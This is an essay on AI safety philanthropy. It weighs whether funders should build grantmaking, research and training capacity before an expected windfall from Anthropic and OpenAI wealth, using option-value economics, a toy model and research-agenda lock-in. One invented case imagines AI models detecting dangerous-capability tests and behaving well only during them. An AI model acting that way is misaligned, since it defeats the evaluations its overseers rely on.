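# Risks that AI safety capacity built in advance is misdirected or entrenched

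## Why AI safety groups are building capacity before the money arrives

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe harm, including humans losing control over them. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how models arrive at their answers, and look for training methods that make models honest and correctable. Other work concerns security, law and government. AI companies fund and do some of this work themselves, and a few governments run their own institutes. Nonprofits, universities and small research groups that depend on donations do much of the rest.

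AI safety groups and their funders expect much more money soon, because people who own shares in AI companies have promised to give away large parts of their wealth. They have begun hiring, training newcomers and founding organizations so that there will be work worth funding when the money arrives. The drawback is that these preparations rely on current guesses about which work matters and how much money is coming.

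### Who pays, and who decides

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It grew out of the giving of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, according to an estimate from early 2025. Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. They were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

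Other funders are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, which directed over $60 million in 2025 and has grown quickly since. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million.

A grantmaker at such a funder works out where the money should go. When a proposal arrives, the grantmaker questions the applicants and writes a recommendation for someone senior to approve. The grantmaker may also ask for a larger budget, or tie the second half of a grant to milestones. Other grants begin without a proposal. A grantmaker notices that nobody is working on some problem, writes a call for projects, and looks for a person who could found an organization to work on it. This can happen quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10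 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Capacity here means the people, organizations, training programmes and grantmaking staff that turn money into AI safety work. Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend in a given period without a sharp fall in the value of each dollar. GiveDirectly, a charity outside AI, illustrates the difference between having money and being able to use it. It sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, so a household without a phone cannot receive it. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes how GiveDirectly raised investment this year to build a supply chain for phones. Until the phones are there, a tenfold rise in donations would reach few new households. In AI safety, the scarce input is people who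 can lead a project, manage a team or judge a grant. They also have a lead time, which is the time between starting to build capacity and that capacity doing useful work.

### The money expected from AI wealth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at that price. The shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). That raised the value of the pledge to about $150 billion. Anticipated funding, meaning money that has been forecast, pledged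 or promised but not yet paid, can lose value as quickly as this pledge gained it.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are a second source of money. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company matches their gifts of shares, at three to one for early hires, and that about half the staff take part. But Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

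Anthropic itself has also committed 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. But this money may not go to outside AI safety groups. The company's example of a use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it keeps its own safety research inside the business.

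The largest single holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

Most talk of a coming windfall goes back to one piece of arithmetic by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools at the valuations of last May:

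- the OpenAI Foundation, about $220 billion
- Anthropic's co-founders, about $90 billion
- Anthropic's employees, about $60 billion

The total is $370 billion. If the owners want to spend 10% of it a year, that is $37 billion. If valuations double and the owners aim for 15%, it is around $100 billion. Spending $37–100 billion a year would add 6–17% to the roughly $600 billion that Americans already give.

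The range covers all causes, and AI safety is so far a small one. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that global development alone could spend $50 billion a year well. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one Anthropic co-founder will give to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children, and animal charities also expect a share. But even a small share would transform AI safety. Three per cent of $37 billion is $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in all of 2026.

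People who know philanthropy well accept the arithmetic but doubt that the figures are precise. In a July 2026 debate, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the total assets at perhaps $400 billion but said the range of outcomes was far wider than a single figure suggests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. Anthropic has now listed. The political theorist Rob Reich, debating with Berger, pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away roughly 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, giving from Ransohoff's $370 billion would be under $6 billion a year.

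Reich is particularly worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for the money to reach a charity. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that the average doesn't show which accounts sit untouched for a lifetime.

The annual flow of donations is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Most employee money will not be available before next spring, and after that the donors decide when to give it.

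### The case for starting now

Capacity takes time to build, so a fair chance of a funding surge, meaning a rise in available money much faster than the field's past growth, is enough to make the case for building early, even without the exact figure. Coefficient Giving argues in roughly these terms that organizations need time to hire, expand and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

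The history of MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, gives a sense of how long capacity takes to build. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to MATS, then a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A donor who wanted such a programme in 2026 could not have bought one at any price if nobody had started building it years earlier, when it looked unimpressive and the money to run it at full size did not exist.

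Grantmakers are the tightest constraint. A rough count from March 2026 found perhaps 30 to 60 people working full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for roughly $17–33 million. A surge in funding would multiply a workload they were already struggling with. At Coefficient Giving, proposals that looked good enough to fund were delayed or rejected because nobody had time to examine them. The organization still names staff time as the main limit on its work. It has tried to hire more staff, with mixed results. In spring 2026 it extended a deadline for lack of applicants, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

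People in the field disagree about why grantmakers are so scarce, and the answer affects how early funders must start building capacity. Some think the job requires six or more years of experience. If so, nobody can train a grantmaker for a 2027 funding surge by starting in 2026, and the field can only hire people away from research and policy jobs, where they are also needed. Others reply that Coefficient Giving has hired people straight out of university who became useful quickly. If new hires can learn that quickly, the case for starting early is weaker, because a funder could wait until the money arrives to recruit.

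The best evidence that grantmaking can grow quickly without the grants getting worse comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. The team made about $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. These figures are narrower than the totals above because they leave out other teams' grants. By the team's own account, the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, the team had too few people in 2024 to find all the good projects available.

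The team was judging its own choices within a year or so, before anyone could tell how valuable most of the research was. Its assessment is decent evidence that promising proposals were plentiful, but much weaker evidence that the extra $100 million did as much good per dollar as the first $40 million. The increase was also far smaller than the one the field is preparing for.

Waiting is risky for two more reasons. First, many people in the field think that AI able to transform the economy may arrive within a few years. If it does, safety work that starts after a slow build-up may come too late to matter. Second, a shortage of grantmakers could lose the field money as well as delay it. New donors who get no sound advice in their first months may give to something else or leave their money in a donor-advised account, and more than a third of those accounts make no grants in a given year.

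Coefficient Giving has acted on this reasoning. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It has recommended another $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity.

### A donor choosing between this year and next

Jeff Kaufman, who had learned from running a biosecurity project how long programmes take to grow, made the case for early giving with a hypothetical example in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025). A donor has $200,000 to give to a favourite charity. Other people will give that charity $1 million this year and, once AI wealth arrives, $10 million next year. The donor can give everything now or give half in each year.

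| | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives $200,000 now | $1.2 million | $10.0 million |
| Donor splits it evenly | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

The two plans differ only in when the charity gets the second $100,000. That money raises the charity's income by 9% if given now, but by only 1% if given next year. Kaufman concluded that it does more good now, especially if it helps the charity prepare to use the later $10 million.

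Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of a year's budget adds the same amount of value, meaning value grows with the logarithm of the budget. The second $100,000 then adds ln(1.2/1.1), or about 0.087, if given this year and ln(10.1/10.0), or about 0.010, if given next year, so giving it early does nearly nine times as much good.

If the surge never comes and other people give $1 million again next year, splitting the donation would have been better, since two budgets of $1.1 million are better than one of $1.2 million and one of $1.0 million. But the loss from giving early is only about 0.008, against a gain of about 0.077 if the surge does come. On these numbers, the donor should give everything now if the chance of a surge is above roughly 10%. This is why people who are quite doubtful about the money still find the argument persuasive.

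Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, the listing could take years, or employees could prefer other causes. Events have since resolved the doubt about timing. The median date on a prediction market at the time was June 2027, and one commenter on Kaufman's post gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list. The argument in another reply has held up better. Large funders can also see a surge coming, and they should move spending forward until a dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. Coefficient Giving's increase from $351 million to over $1 billion looks like such a shift. A small donor to the same groups now has a smaller gap to fill than Kaufman's example assumes.

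Kaufman's example also leaves out the risks of hiring before the money arrives. The donor already has the $200,000, and the calculation treats each year's budget separately. An organization that hires based on a pledge has to dismiss people if the money doesn't come. If the money does come, the organization already has a staff, a plan and a reputation built around a direction chosen before the surge.

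### What could go wrong

Capacity is misdirected when it goes to work that turns out to have little value or to do harm. It is entrenched when it is hard to redirect or close once there is good reason to. Building capacity early could lead to either or both.

Early money may settle the field's research agendas, the problems and methods that groups of researchers pursue together, before anyone knows which are right. Organizations founded for the expected surge in funding may continue regardless of what they achieve. It is hard to tell whether AI safety work has helped, and their leaders may use that difficulty to defend failing work. The skills that training programmes teach today may lose their value as AI systems learn to do the same tasks. The money may never come, as happened in 2022 when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX eliminated a large promised source of AI safety funding.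 If it does come, established organizations and their allies may get most of it for reasons other than merit, and the donors' fortunes are tied to AI companies.

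## The argument against building early, premise by premise

Capacity does serious damage when it is both misdirected and entrenched. Either problem alone does little damage. Three invented cases illustrate this.

### Wrong, stuck or both

A funder pays for a six-month fellowship that trains thirty people to test AI models for one dangerous ability. A year later, the tests turn out to be worthless because models detect them and behave well during them. But the fellows are good programmers on short contracts, and within a few months most of them have found other work in the field. The funder has lost the cost of the fellowship and some time.

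Another donor endows an institute that works on protecting AI models from theft. Its charter rules out any other subject, its staff have permanent contracts, and its director has built a career on the topic. Nobody could redirect this institute, but there is no reason to if theft matters as much as the donor thought. The rigidity may even help the institute survive a year in which donors lose interest. It becomes a problem only if a much better use for the same people turns up.

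If an institute had the same charter, contracts and director but its research led nowhere, it would spend money on salaries every year without helping anyone. It would also hire graduates who would have done more good elsewhere, take up grantmakers' time, and use its reputation to win grants that might have gone to a better group. If its methods also made AI systems more capable, it would do direct harm.

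Real agendas are harder to sort. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside an AI model, has attracted many safety researchers. In the comments on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a user named Buck judged that it had probably been bad for the field overall, because those researchers could have worked on other things. On that view, the agenda was a poor use of people even where its results were sound. Buck was still glad that ARC, the Alignment Research Center, had pursued its own ambitious research, given what people could have known when it began. Even sensible bets can fail, so a funder who backs ten agendas should expect several to fail, and the size of the loss then depends on whether the people working on them can move to other work.

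### Five premises

The argument against building early runs as follows:

1. The field will know more later about which safety work is valuable.
2. Capacity that it builds now will be hard to redirect or close.
3. That capacity will lose value while it waits for the money.
4. The money may not come.
5. If the money does come, the field can build capacity fast enough then.

So funders should wait.

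Each premise is plausible in a weak form, but the conclusion follows only if several of them hold in stronger forms. If capacity is easy to redirect, a funder can build now and change course later, so the prospect of better knowledge is no reason to wait. If nobody will know more in two years, waiting only delays the same guess. Obsolescence and a lack of money make early building more expensive even when today's agendas are right. The premises also don't address the risk that a funder waits and then finds that building takes too long.

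Opinions about which work is valuable can change fast. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at perhaps early 2028. Jurkovic concluded that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off in the six to twelve months that matter, and that they should switch to pressing AI companies to slow down or pause, or to lobbying the governments of California and the United States. If that is right, much of the field's policy capacity is already misdirected, and its remaining value depends on how quickly people can switch to other work.

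Uncertainty about which safety methods will work need not rule out an early commitment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long the company can delay new capabilities. Gan tested rules that fix the shares in advance. Committing before anyone knew the safety technology had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capability. When full-speed development had a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cut that chance to 51%.

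But computing power is among the easiest resources to redirect. A company can move a chip from one experiment to another in an afternoon, and Gan's rules set how much computing power safety research gets, not which method it pursues. The result therefore supports committing general resources early much more strongly than it supports founding an institute around one method.

### What waiting is worth

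Economists have worked out when the prospect of learning more justifies delay. In the classic treatment, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and by the second period the planner will know what each use is worth. A planner who ignores that future knowledge and compares only average benefits will develop too readily.

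The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The OECD gives a fishing fleet as an example of an irreversible investment, since a trawler is good for little except fishing. Some research skills may also have few other uses.

Put an institute in place of the land. In the second period it will be worth 100 if its agenda is right and −40 if it is wrong, with equal chances, and having no institute is worth 0. The average is 30, so a funder who compares averages builds now. A funder who waits for the answer builds only in the good case, and expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The chance to learn before deciding is worth 50 − 30 = 20. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this in general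 form:

option value = E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}

Here B₂(1,θ) is the second-period benefit with the project, B₂(0,θ) is the benefit without it, θ is a fact not yet known, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after learning θ, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing before learning it, using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns θ first can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

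The funder should wait only if the option value of 20 exceeds the value of the work that an institute founded now would do in the first period. If that work is worth 8, waiting is better by 12, but if it is worth 25, the funder should build at once. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that two standard definitions of option value differ in whether they subtract the value of this early work. Arrow and Fisher's definition is the value of learning for someone who waits, which is 20 here. The other, from the economics of business investment, is the net gain from waiting, which is the figure a funder needs and is 12 when the early work is worth 8.

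That second definition comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who applied the same reasoning to companies. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) compares a chance to invest with a call option, which is a right to buy something without an obligation to. Investing uses up the option, so the investment has to do more than cover its cost. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated that for reasonable parameter values a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Pindyck applied the same logic to size in a separate model, and found that under moderate uncertainty a firm should build much less capacity than it would if it could reverse the investment. A funder might take that as a reason to start with a team of ten instead of fifty.

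But the theory does not always favour delay. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, distinguished two options that earlier models had combined. Being able to sell or close a plant later makes a firm more willing to build now, while being able to build the same plant later gives it less reason to. Irreversibility removes the first option, but the reason to wait comes from the second. A funder with no later chance to build could therefore be right to build immediately, even if nobody will ever be able to close the resulting capacity.

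In between, it may be possible to build later, but at a higher cost. Dixit and Pindyck model a firm whose cost of building rises steadily, for instance because rivals are buying up the best land. The faster the cost rises, the less the firm gains by waiting. If it rises fast enough, the firm should follow the ordinary rule and build whenever benefits exceed costs. In AI safety, the equivalent of the best land would be experienced people, since every funder would be bidding for them in a funding surge.

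They also explain why people tend to be unable to exit when they need to. A steelmaker wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is also when nobody else wants to buy one. Likewise, if an AI safety group closed in a funding slump, its staff would be looking for jobs in a field that had stopped hiring.

### Building also teaches

All of this assumes that the knowledge arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher states that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. In AI safety, a good deal of knowledge comes from doing the work. Some group has to try a method before anyone can know whether it catches deceptive models. Running a project also shows who can manage people, and making grants shows who has good judgement.

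Suppose, in the institute example, that only building the institute reveals whether its agenda is right. A funder who waits faces the same even chances in the second period and expects 30. A funder who builds now learns the answer and, if closing a failed institute costs 10, expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, which is 15 more before counting any early work. But if nobody can close the institute, the funder still loses 40 when it proves worthless, so the expected value falls back to 30 and the knowledge doesn't help. This reply to the argument for waiting therefore works only for capacity that people can redirect or shut down.

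The argument for building early in order to learn also justifies less building than its supporters might like. A funder does not learn ten times as much from ten groups trying the same method as from one, and can learn from a pilot that someone else paid for. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) analyses projects that take a long time to finish and whose owners can adjust the pace of spending as they learn more. Calculations that assume a fixed spending plan are a poor guide to such projects. An institute whose second and third years depend on the results of the first is such a project.

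### A simple model

A small model puts the five premises together. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the money comes | 0.8 |
| d | share of its value that early capacity loses before the money comes | 0.2 |
| V | value of capacity that is ready and well aimed | 100 |
| q | chance that today's aim is right | 0.6 |
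| r | redirectable share: the fraction of misdirected capacity that can move to better work at modest cost | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 |
| H | harm done by misdirected capacity that is stuck | 30 |
| X | exit cost: what is lost when an organization shrinks or closes, including harm to its staff's careers | 10 |
| C | cost of building | 20 |
| w | share of V that a late start can still attain | 0.5 |

The two choices are worth:

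Building now = p(1−d)V[q + (1−q)r] − p(1−q)(1−r)H − (1−p)X − C

Waiting = p(wV − C)

A funder who builds now pays C in every case. If the money comes, the capacity retains 1−d of its value, and it is useful if it was aimed correctly or can be redirected. Capacity that is misdirected and cannot be redirected does harm. If the money does not come, the funder also pays the exit cost. A funder who waits pays C only if the money comes, and then gets the share w.

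If r = 0.5, the money comes with probability 0.8 and the capacity has kept 80% of its value, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The capacity is aimed correctly 60% of the time, and half of the remaining 40% can be redirected, so 80% of the 64 is left, or 51.2. Subtracting 4.8 for harm, 2 for the exit cost and 20 for building leaves 24.4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (50 − 20) = 24, so the choice is nearly a tie. Building is worth only 13.8 if r is 0.2, but 35.0 if r is 0.8.

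Accounting for option value adds a comparison with waiting to the ordinary cost-benefit test. At r = 0.2, building returns 33.8 after harm and exit costs, for an outlay of 20. That passes the ordinary test, but building is still a mistake in this model because waiting would do better.

The formula becomes simpler once (1−q)(1−r), the share of capacity that is both wrong and stuck, gets a letter of its own. Call it s. With the other numbers as above,

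Building now = 42 − 88s

If the aim is certainly right, or if all the capacity can be redirected, s is zero and building is worth 42. Building is better than waiting as long as s is below about 20%.

The next table varies q as well as r. Waiting is worth 24 throughout.

| Value of building now | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4 | −0.2 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| q = 0.6 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 35.0 |
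| q = 0.8 | 27.9 | 33.2 | 38.5 |

On these numbers, being able to change course matters more than good foresight. A funder who is wrong more often than right, but whose projects can mostly be redirected, gets 31.4, compared with 27.9 for a funder who is right four times in five but whose projects mostly can't be.

The result depends even more on w, which is how much a late start can still achieve. Waiting is worth 8 if w is 0.3, 24 if it is 0.5 and 40 if it is 0.7. With q at 0.6, building early is worth more than waiting at all three values of r when w is 0.3, and less at all three when w is 0.7. If w is above about 0.73, waiting is worth more even if no capacity is ever wrong and stuck.

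The chance that the money comes, p, also has to be high. With r at 0.5, building early wins only if p is above 0.79. Kaufman's donor in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* needed only about a 10% chance of a surge to justify giving early. That donor supports a charity whose work this year is already valuable, whereas early capacity in this model has no value unless the money arrives. No one knows whether a p of 0.8 is realistic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One reply passed on a 10% estimate from Claude and added that the true figure might be higher.

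The model leaves out several things, most of which favour building early. It doesn't count the useful work that early capacity does before any surge. With r at 0.2, such work would close the gap with waiting if it were worth 10.2. The model also assumes that a late starter always aims correctly. If a late starter had a one-in-five chance of backing worthless work, waiting would be worth 16 instead of 24. Finally, the model doesn't include anything people learn by building.

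It also treats building as all or nothing. Suppose a pilot costs 4 of the 20 and shows whether the agenda is right, early enough to build the rest before the surge. The funder then spends the other 16 if the agenda is right and waits if it is wrong. That plan is worth 0.6 × (64 − 2 − 16) + 0.4 × 24 − 4 = 33.2, well above the value of building everything or building nothing at r = 0.5. It depends on the pilot giving a clear answer in time, which safety research often can't do.

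Other omissions favour waiting. When funders all build at once, they compete for the same few managers and push up C. The redirectable share is also easy to overestimate, because it applies only to capacity that has gone wrong, and watching successful groups adapt easily teaches a funder little about how failing ones behave.

### How fast a late start could be

The value of w depends on lead times, and recent evidence on those is mixed. One programme came together within days. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026), an organizer describes deciding, after funding came through, to launch a two-week programme in San Francisco one week later. It was for prospective founders of AI safety organizations, and nobody had designed it yet. Public announcements brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Five days later the programme had a plan and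 30 participants, and the team was turning good applicants away. Recruiting and vetting were the hardest part. Emails to selected people worked better than public posts and found the most capable participants.

This is good evidence that organizers can recruit participants quickly once they have money, but it is not yet evidence about organizations, because the post appeared on December 2, the day before the programme was due to begin. The speed probably also depended on earlier work, since organizers can email the right people quickly only if they already know who those people are. The programme comes from AI Safety Founders, a network that had already drawn 50 people to a co-founder matching event in the same city and another 17 to its *AI Startup Sprint*.

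Incubators that take founders further are slower. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, opened applications on October 19 for a residency that runs from January 11 to July 2, and founders must have settled on what to build before they apply. But incubators can produce organizations in batches. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* presents the results of a single pilot in London, the Catalyze programme of winter 2024/25. Some of the eleven had already raised initial funding. Eleven is a respectable number for a first attempt, though a list of young organizations doesn't show how many went on to do valuable work.

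Some grant decisions take longer than the one on Tsimerman's institute. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, Astralis Foundation promises a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

A funder who started from nothing when the money arrived and went through these stages in order would need about ten months: eight weeks for the grant, twelve weeks from opening applications to the first day of an incubator, and just under six months of residency. A hurried funder could overlap the stages, but the founders would still have to hire a team afterwards.

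Experienced people are the slowest part of safety capacity to build. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described an earlier period of a year or two in which the organization had money for technical safety work and struggled to spend it. According to Favaloro, it had too few grantmakers, partly because technical ones were hard to hire. When the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. This is close to a direct test of whether money quickly creates capacity, and in that period it did not.

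The same team grew quickly in 2025, so the shortage was not permanent, but it lasted long enough to matter if the money arrives in 2027. Grantmakers also headhunt founders (JulianHazell, 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*), so the shortage slows the founding of organizations too. Coefficient Giving is already looking for founders ahead of the surge through *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public call for them to take on AI safety problems that nobody owns.

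The slow growth of MATS is a poor guide to what a well-funded programme could do, because MATS started with very little money. A programme that started late with $50 million could copy the MATS curriculum and hire its alumni, but it could hire mentors with years of research experience only by taking them from other projects.

Such differences in lead time change what uncertainty implies. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment in projects that are quick to finish. When projects take long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment, and it does so over a wider range as the delay grows. A firm that waits for good news before starting a slow project will still be building while the favorable conditions pass. In an extreme version of this result, from *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, the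 best plan beyond a certain delay is the same as it would be without uncertainty, provided future benefits count as much as present ones. For AI safety, this suggests waiting to set up short courses and events, but starting early to develop grantmakers, research leads and managers.

AI could shorten the delay. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026) discusses spending philanthropic money on AI labour during a period of very rapid AI progress. If donors can buy research from AI agents by the hour, they can get work done without first hiring researchers, and w rises. Someone would still have to choose the problems and check the results, so experienced people would remain scarce.

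Short timelines reduce what a late start can achieve. If Anthropic employees' money becomes available in spring 2027, an organization that takes ten months to found opens in early 2028, around Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence. On that schedule, w is close to zero for any organization that waits for the money. But an institute founded today would also be too late if it needed two years to become useful. If Jurkovic is right, the only capacity worth building early is capacity that can do useful work within months.

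## How research agendas become fixed

Whether capacity built early can change direction depends partly on what other researchers work on. One researcher can switch topics in a few months, but a popular topic offers more colleagues, software and benchmarks, so the best topic for each researcher depends on what the others are doing. A field can therefore stay with an agenda that most of its members would not choose if they were starting again.

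### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not the best available. Agenda lock-in is the same process in research. Each researcher, tool and benchmark on an agenda makes the next one easier to add, until newcomers join even if they would otherwise have preferred a different agenda.

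An earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the simple example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else follows. Offering a few drivers a small reward for switching would then achieve nothing.

Suppose researchers enter a field one at a time and choose between agendas A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The first researcher gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred agenda or 8 from the other, and every earlier researcher on an agenda adds 0.1 to its payoff. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, uses these figures to explain Arthur's model. If n_A and n_B are the numbers already working on each agenda, someone who prefers B will still choose A when

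8 + 0.1n_A > 10 + 0.1n_B, or n_A − n_B > 20

After that everyone chooses A. If the order of arrival is like a series of coin tosses, it takes 441 arrivals on average for one agenda to gain a lead of 21. If each earlier researcher adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 is enough, which takes only 121 arrivals on average. The wait grows with the square of the lead needed, so a field whose members rely heavily on each other's tools can settle on an agenda much sooner.

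In that example neither agenda is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which one of them is better in the long run:

| Researchers already on the agenda | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and picks A, so B never gets its first researcher.

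A funder could pay people to start on B, but this costs more as A grows. If nobody has started on either agenda, the funder has to cover a pay gap of 6 for the first researcher, 5.7 for the second, and so on until 20 people have joined and B pays as well as A. The total is 63. If 50 people already work on A, the gap starts at 11, the funder has to support 37 people, and the total is 207. Building a lot of early capacity around one agenda is risky because it makes changing course more expensive, and in this example it more than triples the cost.

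The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such traps. If B is better, someone has a reason to organize the switch, as when a company sells a new product below cost to win its first customers. In AI safety, a large funder could similarly pay for B's first twenty researchers, without needing to earn the money back. But the funder would have to know that B was better. Puffert replies that the disputed cases typically involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, and Paul David, another economist, had warned that lock-in may happen before anyone knows the payoffs. Early AI safety is a similar case, because the payoffs of its research agendas are hard to foresee.

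Increasing returns also have limits. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Arthur showed that under diminishing returns, competing technologies share the market and early accidents stop affecting the outcome. Research can also have diminishing returns. Once two hundred people are working on an agenda, the easy problems are gone, and an ambitious newcomer may do better elsewhere. A field locks in to an agenda only while the benefits of working on the same problems as others outweigh the crowding.

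### How mentors, funders and tools add to a lead

Training programmes pass on research agendas through mentors, who offer projects, pick applicants who suit those projects and supervise the work. Applicants who want a place learn the methods that mentors use. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page for applicants to one group of projects, most fellows will work closely with one or two mentors on something that fits the mentors' ongoing research. Anthropic's fellowship pays for work on some of the company's highest-priority safety questions. More than 200 people have taken part in it since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it.

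The topics in these two programmes overlap heavily. OpenAI's mentors cover scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors), AI control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries), interpretability, adversarial robustness, and security. Anthropic's fellowship offers all five, plus model welfare and model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them).

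The overlap may mean that these are the right topics, and other training is broader. The winter 2026 cohort at MATS also had tracks in theory, policy and governance, forecasting, biosecurity and founding organizations. Anthropic has also widened its range of mentors. But the programmes list topics without the number of fellows on each, so the lists don't show whether training is getting narrower.

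Trainees can become mentors quickly. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes a doctoral student who was already a mentor and team co-lead at another organization, Meridian Impact. The team studied whether models' written reasoning faithfully reflects how they reach their answers, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded part of its work. If careers often move this fast, a mentor's choice of topic can reach a second generation of trainees within a year or two.

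David gave training a similar role in his history of the QWERTY keyboard. Schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave learners another reason to choose QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that the rival Dvorak keyboard is at most 2–6% more efficient. If they are right, the world may have lost very little by locking in to QWERTY, since an early lead in training does damage only if the alternative was much better.

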